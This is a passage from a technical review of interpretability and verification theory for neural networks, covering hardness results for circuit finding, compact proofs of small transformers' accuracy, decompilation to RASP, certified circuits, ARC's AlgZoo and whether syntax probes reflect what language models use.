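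Adolfi and colleagues defend their focus on worst cases by citing experiments in which existing search methods disagreed with one another or found circuits that did not behave like the full network. We would expect these results if finding circuits were hard in practice, but they could also occur because the methods are poor or because the behaviour has no small circuit.

### Which results depend on assumptions

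Some of these results are unconditional. Others depend on conjectures that most experts believe but nobody has proved.

| Result | Networks covered | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|
| No program can test equivalence with a probabilistic automaton (Marzouk and de la Higuera) | Recurrent, with exact fractions and inputs of any length | None |
| No program can test whether any input is accepted (Sälzer and colleagues) | Hard-attention transformers, with inputs of any length | None |
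| The same test can take exponential time (Sälzer and colleagues) | Transformers with fixed precision | None |
| The same test, and testing equivalence, can take exponential memory (Bergsträßer and colleagues) | Transformers in which each position attends to one other | None |
| Finding a circuit of limited size can take more than polynomial time (Adolfi and colleagues) | Multilayer perceptrons | P ≠ NP |
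| Keeping the network shallow does not make that search manageable (Adolfi and colleagues) | Multilayer perceptrons | FPT ≠ W[1] |

Bergsträßer and colleagues also write that their problems take doubly exponential time under "standard complexity-theoretic assumptions". They do not name the assumptions, so their claim about time is less secure than the one about memory.

In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about 3-SAT (Fortnow, "The Exponential Time Refutation", Computational Complexity blog, 2026). 3-SAT is the problem of making a set of conditions true when each one involves three true-or-false variables. Impagliazzo and Paturi (2013) define the hypothesis as the claim that, for some δ > 0, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem with n variables in 2^(δn) steps. They called it a hypothesis rather than a conjecture because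 they were agnostic about its truth. According to Aaronson (2026), the model's algorithm takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps, so the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n.

That is still much slower than polynomial time, so it leaves P versus NP open and does not change which problems are NP-hard. None of the results in the table assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis directly, but the hypothesis implied that FPT ≠ W[1], and this was one of the main reasons to believe the last assumption in the table. The refutation does not show that FPT = W[1], but the result about shallow networks now has less support than when Adolfi and colleagues published it.

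### What this means for a real model

The undecidability theorems do not apply to the models people use, because these have a maximum input length and a fixed number of bits for each value. In principle, a program could answer any question about such a model's outputs by trying every input. But if the model accepts 100,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^500,000 inputs of that length, which is far too many to try.

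Treating the model as a finite automaton does not help either. A recurrent network with 1,000 hidden units and 16 bits per unit is a finite automaton, so it has an equivalent minimal automaton and all the theorems about finite automata apply. But the minimal automaton can have up to 2^16,000 states, or about 10^4,816, so an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states is too slow to use.

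The hardness theorems concern methods that must work on every network of a certain kind, so they do not show that any particular trained network is hard to analyse. Their proofs use networks designed to simulate computers, check tilings or run enormous counters, and a network that has learned subject-verb agreement may be nothing like these.

Structure can make a problem easy even if its general form is hard. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, considers whether a system could make the same decisions without one of its inputs. In general this is coNP-complete, about as hard as proving that a 3-SAT problem has no solution. Simas also examines a classifier that recognises digits from 16 blocks of an image, each with four possible values, which gives about 4.3 billion combinations. On 510 test inputs, 11 blocks were enough to reproduce every prediction, but 15 were necessary over all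 the combinations.

Simas established this without trying all 4.3 billion inputs, because the classifier is a decision tree. Each of its final branches gives the same prediction for a whole group of inputs, so comparing the branches is enough. A neural network doesn't come with a list of branches, so anyone who wants a similar proof about one has to find some structure in its weights that lets them check many inputs at once.

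### What a network can express and what training finds

Much of the theory of networks concerns expressivity, meaning which languages a given type of network can recognise with suitable weights. A theorem that rules out a language for every choice of weights also applies to every trained network that meets the theorem's assumptions. But training may never find suitable weights, even when a theorem proves they exist.

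Michael Hahn proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that transformers with hard attention cannot recognise PARITY at every length. For softmax attention, he proved that changing a single symbol has less effect on the output as the string gets longer. For example, if a transformer spreads its attention evenly, flipping one bit changes the average by 0.001 over 1,000 bits, but by only 0.00001 over 100,000 bits. Flipping any bit should reverse the answer to PARITY, so the transformer becomes less confident as strings get longer.

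A transformer can classify a string correctly by only a tiny margin. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak built a softmax transformer by hand that recognises PARITY at every length. The transformers that Adriaensen and Maene trained on PARITY failed on long strings, though they had only one layer and may have lacked the capacity to do better.

Bergsträßer and colleagues point out that transformers with fixed precision can recognise only some of the regular languages. For example, these transformers cannot recognise the language of strings that consist of an even number of *a*'s and nothing else. Recurrent networks with fixed precision can recognise every regular language, although transformers can describe some of the languages they recognise far more compactly.

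The theory can also underestimate a trained network. In Merrill's idealisation, the LSTM can count, but the GRU, a similar recurrent network, is only a finite automaton. Even the idealised LSTM cannot recognise strings made up of a sequence, a # and the same sequence in reverse, such as *abb*#*bba*. Trained networks sometimes exceeded these limits. Adding noise during training seemed to make it harder for them to learn strategies that the idealisation excludes, presumably because noise blurs the small differences between activations that these strategies rely on.

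The positive results in this idealisation are also limited. If the idealised network recognises a language, then for any chosen length there are ordinary weights that classify all shorter strings correctly, but these weights may fail on longer strings, as the counter with weights of 1.001 and 0.999 does.

Bergsträßer and colleagues call it an open question whether training produces the highly succinct transformers that make verification so computationally demanding, and they describe the experimental evidence as mixed. They suggest looking for types of transformer that cannot encode large counters, since these might take less computation to verify.

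## What has been proved about trained networks

The hardness results do not rule out proofs about individual networks. Researchers have produced several such proofs since 2024, mostly about very small networks.

### A proof about finding the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task they call Max-of-K (here K = 4). Each transformer started from different random weights and has one layer, one attention head, no feedforward part and 8,320 weights. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92 per cent of all possible sequences.

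The theorem for each transformer is that it gives the right answer on at least X per cent of all sequences of four numbers. The proof consists of a program that calculates X from the network's weights and a pen-and-paper argument that the program never returns more than the true accuracy, whatever the weights. Checking the proof requires rerunning the program, so the researchers measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. A compact proof needs far fewer operations than running the network on every input.

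Running the network on every input is also a proof, by brute force. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, sequences of four numbers, and Gross says in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025) that running them all takes about a minute. Each extra number multiplies the work by at least 64, so at that rate sequences of ten numbers would take more than 130,000 years.

To find a shorter proof, the researchers first worked out how the networks find the largest number. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1, almost regardless of their order, and copies what it attends to into the output. If a sequence contains a 50 and three 45s, the 50 gets about 99 per cent of the attention, but if the other three numbers are 49s, it gets only about 53 per cent.

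This mechanism makes most of the 16.8 million runs unnecessary. Take the sequence 20, 50, 7, 31. The last number is treated separately because the network makes its prediction from that position. Attention computes a weighted average, so a 20 and a 7 together cannot pull the output further from the right answer than two 20s or two 7s would, whichever is worse. If the network is right on 20, 50, 20, 31 and on 7, 50, 7, 31, with the first three numbers in any order, it is also right on the original sequence. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most one distinct number besides the largest and the last. Gross and colleagues call it the cubic proof because the computation it needs grows with 64³ instead of 64⁴. Calculating the effect of each part of the network once and reusing the results saves much more computation.

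The sub-cubic proofs check fewer than 64³ cases. Numbers well below the largest receive little attention, so the program can group them and assume that the most harmful one is present. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (about 141 trillion) | 99.9 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2 |
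| Sub-cubic, with a cruder treatment of sums | 2²¹ | 34.9 |

The cubic proof takes about 4.2 million (2²²) times fewer operations than brute force. On these figures, someone who didn't know the mechanism and used only as many operations as the cubic proof could run the network on just four of the 16.8 million sequences, which would prove an accuracy of at least 0.00002 per cent.

The two sub-cubic proofs differ in how they find the lowest possible value of a sum. Suppose that as y goes from 0 to 10, one quantity falls from 0 to −10 and another rises from 0 to 10. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate minimums gives −10, because the minimums occur at different values of y. Gross and colleagues reduced this error by moving the average effect of y from one quantity to the other before taking the minimums. They could tell where to do this because they knew which parts of the network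 hardly varied with which numbers. This doubled the accuracy they could prove without noticeably increasing the computation required.

They compared 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds and relied on more knowledge of the mechanism. The brute-force proof treats the network as an unexplained table of 2³⁰ numbers, one score for each of the 64 possible answers to each sequence, while the cubic proof leaves only about 2¹⁴ numbers unexplained. Among sub-cubic proofs of the same length, the bound was stronger for networks whose attention came closer to depending only on a number's size.

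### Why small errors weaken the bound

Attending to larger numbers and copying them only approximately describes what these networks do. The remaining activity is small and has no apparent structure, and in practice most of it cancels out. But unless a proof establishes that these errors cancel, it has to allow for the worst case. Suppose there are 100 errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01, and the right answer leads by 0.5. With random signs, the errors typically add up to about 0.1, so the network is still right. But if the proof can't rule out that they all have the same sign, it has to allow for a total of 1, which exceeds the lead, so the proof fails.

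Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the matrix that determines attention, which is the product of several smaller matrices. Replacing the product with a single simple pattern introduces only a small error. To save operations, they tried simplifying each factor separately, without multiplying the factors together. The worst-case error was then orders of magnitude larger than the true one, and the bound became vacuous, guaranteeing essentially nothing.

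Training a network to suppress its noise might help, but activity that is noise for one task may be useful for another. Gross gave Filan the example of random directions in a space with many dimensions, which are almost always nearly perpendicular and so barely interfere with one another. Confirming this for 10,000 directions takes about 50 million pairwise comparisons. Gross suggested rearranging the network so that the directions follow a systematic pattern, which would make it possible to check them with less computation.

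### Proofs as tests of explanations

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that researchers can use compact proofs to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, whatever method produced it. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) did this for networks that earlier researchers had explained in two different ways.

The networks have one hidden layer and combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Swapping the first two objects twice, for example, restores the original order. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs. One earlier explanation was that the networks represent rearrangements as matrices and multiply them. The other was that hidden units sort rearrangements into classes, such as all those that move the first object to third place. Wu and colleagues found a structure that accounts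 for both. The weights of each hidden unit come from a small set of vectors, and a rearrangement only swaps these vectors among themselves. A network built exactly this way treats all pairs alike, so testing one pair is enough.

Their program builds this idealised network from the real one's weights and calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others. The real network may score the right answer lower or a wrong answer higher, so the program also calculates the most that this lead could shrink. If the lead is 10 and it can shrink by at most 6, the real network must also be right. The proved accuracy is the share of pairs that pass this test.

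Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and proved lower bounds on their accuracy. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The bound was at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks and zero for about half. A proof based on the explanation in terms of classes gave a bound of zero for all 100.

When the researchers inspected the networks that had failed, they found that many did not have the structure they had described. Some lacked part of the required set of hidden units. In the 55 networks without such defects, the average bound was 91.7 per cent. The failed proofs had therefore revealed real gaps in the explanation. A zero bound does not refute an explanation, though, because a better translation of the explanation into a proof might give a higher bound. Wu and colleagues also repeated interventions that earlier researchers had used to test the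 explanation in terms of classes, but on a network for which it could not be true. The results still appeared to support it. In this case, a tight bound was much stronger evidence for an explanation than a successful intervention.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that do addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2 if the clock has 12 hours. It reports that earlier researchers had either left the feedforward layer unexplained or described it by listing its output for every input, which is no shorter than brute force. The paper proposes that the layer performs numerical integration, which approximates an area by adding up thin strips. According to Wu and colleagues, this explanation makes it possible to bound the network's error in linear time.

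### From hand-written proofs to a language model

Each of these proofs required a person to study one task and devise an argument for it. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a general procedure based on crosscoders. A crosscoder is a small network trained to describe the activations in all layers of a larger network as a combination of a few features from a shared list. If the description were perfect, a proof could use the features and skip most of the larger network's calculations.

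Because the description is imperfect, the proof has to track its error from layer to layer. If the error before a layer is at most ε and the layer can magnify differences at most K times, the error afterwards is at most Kε plus any new error the layer adds. With K = 3 and a new error of 0.1 per layer, the bound grows from 0.1 to 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0 over four layers. The researchers tried the approach on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with about 33 million weights that writes simple stories. Their bounds were vacuous for the whole model and useful only within individual feedforward layers.

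Much of the new error comes from features that interact. If two features contribute 3 and −2 to a ReLU unit, the unit outputs max(0, 3 − 2) = 1. Treating the features separately gives max(0, 3) + max(0, −2) = 3. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty that encourages one feature to dominate at each unit. Keeping only the dominant feature then preserved about 60 per cent of a feedforward layer's performance, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary crosscoder. A stronger penalty made the dominant features even more important but made the crosscoder's full description of the layer less accurate.

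AI systems might eventually write such proofs. Gross told Filan that it is hard to know how far to trust an AI system's labels for a network's units, but that anyone can grade a proof by its length and the tightness of its bound. *TorchLean* (2026), a framework for defining networks and stating claims about them in Lean, supplies some of the necessary tools. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. Some calculations can still run outside Lean, for example on graphics processors, and the framework shows which claims depend on them.

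### A network that is right at every length

All the results so far concern a finite set of inputs, but a network for a formal language should be right on strings of every length. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, built an LSTM by hand that does this for *aⁿbⁿ*. Their strings come from a grammar that adds an *a*…*b* pair with probability 0.7 and stops with probability 0.3. After an *a*, the correct prediction is therefore *a* with probability 0.7 and *b* with probability 0.3. After a *b*, the correct prediction is *b* until there are as many *b*s as *a*s, and then the end of the string.

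The network has three memory cells. One holds the number of *a*'s minus the number of *b*'s, and the other two hold the constant 1. An LSTM has gates, units with outputs between 0 and 1 that control what enters and leaves its memory. Lan and colleagues used weights as large as 254 to push the gates so close to 0 or 1 that each letter changes the count by exactly 1 after rounding. The network then gives the right probabilities for every n, assuming the counter can grow without limit. In 32-bit arithmetic the counter would stop at 16,777,216, because adding 1 and rounding gives the same number.

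Training did not find this solution. The researchers tried 3,360 combinations of settings for LSTMs of the same design and chose the network with the lowest error on a separate set of strings. This network was correct up to n = 72, although its training data only went up to n = 21. At n = 73 it began to accept strings with one *b* too few. It had learned to count imperfectly, like the counter with weights of 1.001 and 0.999.

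Lan and colleagues argue that the training objective causes the failure. The frequencies in a sample of 1,000 strings are never exactly 70 and 30 per cent, so a network that fits the sample's chance variations can have a slightly lower prediction error than the correct network. To discourage such fitting, researchers often add a penalty for large weights, equal to the sum of their absolute values (L1) or of their squares (L2). But these penalties also discourage the large weights that make the hand-built counter exact. A weight of 127 adds 127 to the L1 penalty and 16,129 to the L2 penalty, whereas a weight of 0.457 adds less than 0.5 to either.

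Minimum description length (MDL) penalises the number of bits needed to write down a network's weights. Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction and encode its numerator and denominator. In this encoding, 127 takes about 19 bits, but 0.457, or 457/1000, takes 41. The table gives the lowest training loss they found in the region around each network.

| Objective | Near the hand-built network | Near the best trained network |
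|---|---|---|
| Prediction error only | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| With L1 penalty (× 0.1) | 250 | 16.7 |
| With L2 penalty (× 0.1) | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| MDL | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Only MDL clearly favours the hand-built network. It was also the only one of the three penalised objectives to reach its lowest point at that network, among the networks in the surrounding region. Lan and colleagues examined only a small part of the space of possible weights, so they cannot rule out a wrong network with an even better MDL score, or a correct one that L1 or L2 would select.

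Standard training also can't minimise MDL directly, because it follows the slope of the objective, and the number of bits in a fraction changes in jumps. In 2022, Lan and other colleagues instead used an evolutionary search, which produced recurrent networks that are correct on every string for *aⁿbⁿ* and for the Dyck language with one type of bracket. These networks learned from examples, but not by the method used to train today's language models.

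### Translating a transformer into a program

A program is usually easier to reason about than a list of weights. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate trained transformers into a version of RASP, a small programming language. Two of its operations together correspond to attention. "Select" scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one, and "aggregate" averages information from those positions, weighted by the scores. An element-wise operation transforms each position separately, as a feedforward layer does.

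The researchers proved that every transformer of the GPT-2 type has an exactly equivalent program if its layer normalisation is linear. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a vector, divides the result by the vector's standard deviation, and then applies learned weights. It counts as linear here if dividing by the same constant every time would leave the network's outputs unchanged. This is not guaranteed. The first two steps turn both (1, 3) and (1, 5) into (−1, 1), dividing by 1 in the first case and by 2 in the second. Dividing by 1 both times would turn (1, 5) into (−2, 2), which could change the network's outputs. In the experiments, the condition tended to hold approximately for networks that also worked on strings longer than those in training.

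The exact program is usually too long to read, because it needs a separate variable for every path through the network. On the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, the program had 56 lines for a transformer with one layer of four heads and 16,201,616 lines for one with four such layers. Huang and colleagues therefore remove parts of the program that have little effect on the output. Where possible, they also replace learned matrices with simple operations such as "find the same symbol" or "go back one position". Removing parts alone reduced both programs to three lines.

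The theorem does not cover these shortened programs. A decompilation counted as successful if the program matched the network's predictions on at least 90 per cent of random inputs of up to 150 symbols. The networks had up to four layers and were trained on strings of up to about 50 symbols.

| Tasks | Network worked on longer strings | Of these, decompiled | Network failed on longer strings | Of these, decompiled |
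|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues think the networks that failed on longer strings probably contain no short program. They may be right, but decompilation also failed on five formal languages for which the network did work on longer strings, so a failed decompilation is not good evidence on its own that a network contains no short program.

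One successful example is the program for brackets of one type, nested up to four deep. It attends equally to every symbol so far, including a marker at the start of the string, which gives each symbol's share of the total. After `(()`, the shares are 1/4 for the start marker, 2/4 for opening brackets and 1/4 for closing brackets. The shares alone don't determine how many symbols there are, but there is always exactly one start marker, so its share represents one symbol. Opening brackets exceed closing brackets by 1/4, the same as the start marker's share, so the current depth is 1.

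An element-wise operation then applies three rules. An opening bracket may come next if the depth is below four, a closing bracket may come next if the depth is above zero, and the string may end if the depth is zero. After ((), the depth is one, so either bracket may come next but the string may not end. Wen and colleagues had proved that uniform attention can handle nested brackets, and this network learned a solution of that kind. The networks for depths of two and twelve used more complicated versions, which gave opening and closing brackets different amounts of attention.

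### Circuits with certificates

Researchers usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs, but a circuit that matches the network on those inputs may not match it on slightly different ones. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove that circuits match the network over continuous regions of inputs, such as all the images that differ from a given image by no more than a small amount. They use a verifier, a program that calculates the range of values a network's outputs can take. For example, if x is between 1 and 2 and y is between 0 and 1, a verifier can calculate that max(0, 2x − y) is between 1 and 4.

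To certify a circuit, the researchers combine it with the whole network in one larger network and use the verifier to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance. They certify two properties. Input robustness means that the circuit matches the network on every input in the region while the activations outside the circuit stay fixed (at zero in these experiments). Patching robustness means that the circuit matches the network on a given set of inputs when the activations outside the circuit take any values that inputs in the region can produce.

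The table compares circuits that passed a test on sampled inputs with circuits certified for input robustness. The second column gives the share of the first group that matched the network throughout the region. For certified circuits, the share is 100 per cent by construction.

| Images | Sampled circuits that are robust (%) | Components, sampled / certified | Time to find a certified circuit (seconds) |
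|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 46.5 | 16.5 / 19.2 | 2,971 |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2 | 12.6 / 15.8 | 612 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6 | 28.9 / 29.6 | 991 |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 9.5 | 5.8 / 6.8 | 180 |

The certified circuits were only slightly larger, but the sampled ones took less than a second to find. The components were single units for MNIST and, for the rest, convolutional filters, which detect a pattern anywhere in an image.

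Hadad and colleagues also prove results about circuit size. A circuit may contain unnecessary parts even if removing any one of them breaks it. Suppose three components hold the bits B, A and A, and the output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two A's cancel, so the output is B. Removing one A breaks the circuit, but removing both does not. This problem cannot occur if adding components never stops a circuit from matching the network, and they give conditions on the certified regions that guarantee that property. Under those conditions, testing the components one at a time and dropping each one whose removal doesn't break the circuit leaves no unnecessary parts. A different circuit might still be smaller, so they also calculate a lower limit on the size of any valid circuit. In some runs their circuit reached that limit, which proves that it was as small as possible.

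These certificates cover small image classifiers used in verification research, such as a residual network for CIFAR-10, and apply only near the chosen images. Current verifiers cannot handle the largest models. A certificate also does not specify the circuit's algorithm, so a person still has to work that out.

### Explaining networks with a few hundred weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tries to avoid the problem of worst-case errors by seeking estimates instead of guarantees. An estimate must follow from the network's structure rather than from trying examples, and ARC judges it by whether it is at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 weights. ARC has closely studied three of the recurrent networks, each of which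 outputs the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Does ARC understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | wrong about once in 13,000 lists | Fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No |

The second-largest of two numbers, x₀ and x₁, is the smaller one. The 10-weight network's answer depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, comparing a₀ with a₁ proves that the sign is always right. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048, so the boundary between the network's two answers almost coincides with the line x₀ = x₁. The network is wrong in the thin wedges between the boundary and that line, which make up about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, or 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured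 error rate. Estimating such a rare error by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

The number of regions grows exponentially as the list gets longer, so checking each one is not practical for the 432-weight network. ARC looked for meaningful quantities in the network's 16 hidden units and found that some units track the largest number seen so far with one entry left out. For the list 3, 9, 5, leaving out each number in turn gives maximums of 9, 5 and 9. The smallest of these, 5, is the second-largest number in the list. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network with 22 hidden units that is 99 per cent accurate.

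ARC could not match most of the trained network's hidden units to those of the hand-built one. It used the sparse connections of five units, but most of the other 11 have too many strong connections for this kind of analysis. The approximations that worked for the simpler units also become less accurate for more complex ones. ARC has therefore challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as random sampling does, and would regard success as a major breakthrough.

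## Whether what a probe can read is what the network uses

Suppose a network predicts the verb after "Near the dogs, the boy". One unit holds the number of the subject, "boy", as −1 for singular or +1 for plural. A second unit holds the number of the first noun, "dogs", on the same scale. Only the second unit affects the choice between "is" and "are", because the weight from the first unit to the output is zero. A probe on the first unit always reads the subject's number correctly, yet the network outputs "are". After "The boy near the dogs", both units hold −1 and the network correctly outputs "is". A researcher who tested only sentences like this one would see an accurate probe and correct verbs, and might wrongly conclude that the network uses the first unit to choose the verb.

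Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, call an encoding "functional" if the network relies on it and "spurious" if a probe can extract the property from it but the network does not rely on it. A network can use only properties that can be extracted from its activations, but it may not use all of them.

### Do better probe scores go with better grammar?

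If networks rely on the syntax that probes find, we might expect those with more readable syntax to do better on grammar tests. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, checked this on 32 transformers with 14 million to 8 billion weights. They trained three syntax probes on each: Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, a variant that can only rotate the activations and then stretch or shrink each dimension, and a probe that picks out the word that each word depends on.

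The researchers chose each probe's layer using ordinary English text, then applied the probe to the grammatical sentence in every BLiMP minimal pair. They scored each probe by the share of correct links it found and compared that score with the model's accuracy on BLiMP.

A generally better model might have both richer activations and better grammar, so the two scores could rise together even if the model did not use the syntax. The researchers therefore added a control probe that predicts how similar two words are according to GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors that ignore context. This probe compared only words with the same part of speech, so that it would not pick up syntax indirectly.

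They then fitted a straight line across the 32 models:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score.

| Probe | Slope (β₁) | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotating variant | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, on the structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |

The slope for the structural probe means that a model whose probe found 10 percentage points more of the links would score about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. If there were no real relationship, chance would produce a slope at least that far from zero about 12 per cent of the time. The line accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation between models (adjusted R²). The control probe, which has nothing to do with sentence structure, did nearly as well.

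The results were no better for the parts of BLiMP that seem to depend most on syntax. The structural probe's slope was −0.108 for subject–verb agreement and −0.028 for filler–gap dependencies, neither significant. The exception was anaphor agreement, which tests whether a model prefers "themselves" to "herself" after "Many girls insulted". The structural probe accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in that case (p = 0.019, corrected for testing 13 phenomena), and the rotating variant for 36 per cent.

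Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this is a coincidence, because the control probe accounted for 30 per cent of the variation on irregular word forms, where it should have been irrelevant. That is a good reason for caution, but it does not explain the exception, because the control probe did not predict anaphor agreement and including it in the regression barely changed the structural probe's slope.

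A score averaged over all the links in a sentence could also hide whether the probe found the one that matters. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the critical link is between "prints" and "aggravate", because the noun determines the verb's form. The researchers took four difficult sets of BLiMP pairs and checked whether the structural probe found the critical link in the same cases that the model got right. In three of the four sets, the two results matched only 40 to 60 per cent of the time for most models, about as often as two coin tosses would.

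The match rate is hard to interpret without knowing the accuracy of both the probe and the model. If a probe finds the link in 90 per cent of sentences and the model gets 50 per cent of the pairs right, the match rate must lie between 40 and 60 per cent, however closely the two results are connected. The accuracies varied widely between models, so this limit cannot explain every case.

A further test compared sentences within each model. If a model relied on the tree the probe finds, the probe should score higher on the pairs the model gets right than on the pairs it gets wrong. This difference was significant for five or more of the 32 models in only 8 of BLiMP's 67 sets.

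### What a comparison between models can tell us

The regressions compare models with one another, but a claim about mechanism is about a single model. Suppose models A and B both use a syntax tree to choose verbs, and both get 90 per cent of the pairs right. A linear probe finds 80 per cent of the links in A but only 60 per cent in B, because B stores its tree in a nonlinear form. The probe's score does not indicate which model has better grammar, even though both models use their trees.

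Now suppose that models C and D choose verbs using only word statistics, and that probes find trees in both. D is larger, so it has better statistics and a more readable tree. The probe's score therefore predicts grammatical accuracy even though neither model uses its tree.

Thirty-two models are also too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The structural probe's published slope and p-value give a 95 per cent confidence interval for the slope of roughly −0.04 to 0.30. At the upper end, a probe score 10 points higher would correspond to a BLiMP score 3 points higher. The models are not fully independent either, since they include four sizes each of GPT-2, Pythia and T5.

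The study is therefore good evidence against using probe scores to judge how well a model knows grammar. It is much weaker evidence about whether any one model uses the syntax that probes find, though the comparison of sentences within models is some evidence that the models don't. Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on the models. They remark that their results were mainly negative, so they had no correlation whose causes they could investigate. But an intervention could reveal that a model uses its tree even without a correlation, as models A and B show.

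### When the probe is at fault

Some of the mismatch may come from the probes. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) studied the structural probe and the Polar Probe, an extension that also predicts the direction and type of each link. They trained both on ordinary English, using activations from Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large, then tested them on 80,000 artificial sentences that varied one feature at a time.

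Both probes favoured links between nearby words. Adding adverbs to place a subject and its verb three words apart, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", reduced accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points. Accuracy also fell for links deep in the tree, and at a depth of ten in natural text, the trained probes did no better than distances between the raw activations. The predictability of the words made little difference.

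In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the Polar Probe tended to link the verb to both "keys" and "cabinet", which gives the wrong tree. The difficult agreement pairs in BLiMP also have another noun between the subject and the verb, so a probe could miss the subject-verb link even if the model represented it correctly.

The Polar Probe made more of these errors when the two nouns had the same number, as in "The mouse by the cat moves". Earlier studies had found that language models choose the verb more confidently in such sentences. The two findings are compatible, because a model that wrongly linked "moves" to "cat" would still choose the correct singular verb.

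Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several possible causes of these errors. Most links in the training text join neighbouring words, which could bias a probe towards such links. The models might store syntax in a nonlinear form that a linear probe distorts, or they might represent the structure incorrectly themselves. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. The probes still recovered trees far better than the raw activations or a baseline that used only the distance between words.

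### Probes that outperform the model's probabilities

The best recent case for probes comes from Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*. They trained a linear probe to distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones without human judgements of grammaticality. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged each one by inserting random tokens, deleting tokens or shuffling five neighbouring tokens. For example, "What is his usual food, Nelly?" became "What his , Nelly?". The probe learned to separate the originals from the damaged versions using the activations at the last token.

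The researchers then tested the probe on BLiMP and two other English collections, which contain subtler errors than the training data. On all three, it separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the models' own probabilities did. It did worse than the probabilities on pairs of grammatical sentences in which one described something implausible. The correlation between the probe's scores and the probabilities was between 0.09 and 0.47, so the scores did not simply reflect how likely a sentence was.

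The same probe, trained only on English, also worked in other languages. The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B. For Swedish, Italian and Russian, the figure is the chance that a random acceptable sentence scores higher than a random unacceptable one. For Dutch and Chinese, it is the share of minimal pairs ranked correctly. Guessing would give 0.50 in every row.

| Language | Model's probabilities | Probe |
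|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Italian | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Dutch (minimal pairs) | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Chinese (minimal pairs) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

On the Dutch pairs, the probabilities did better than the probe in all four models tested.

These results show that the activations contain information about grammaticality that the probabilities do not clearly reveal. The models may not use that information, or they may use it while other influences on probability hide its effect. Suppose a model subtracts 5 from the log probability of every ungrammatical sentence. An ungrammatical sentence made of common words might score −40 − 5 = −45, while a grammatical sentence made of rare words scores −60. The ungrammatical sentence would still get the higher probability, even though the model applied the penalty.

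Another problem is that the probe reads activations at the last token. These models predict each token from the activations at earlier tokens, so the last token's activations can affect only what comes after the sentence. The model cannot have used them to compute the probability that the researchers compared with the probe. Similar information may exist earlier in the sentence, where it could affect the model's predictions. To test whether it does, researchers would have to change it there and see whether the probabilities of the next words changed.

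Wang and colleagues also found that the probe worked well with about ten well-chosen units out of the many thousands in all layers. Randomly chosen units did less well but still carried some of the signal. Because the information is spread so widely, a probe could easily read a copy that has no effect on the output.

### Predicting activations from syntax

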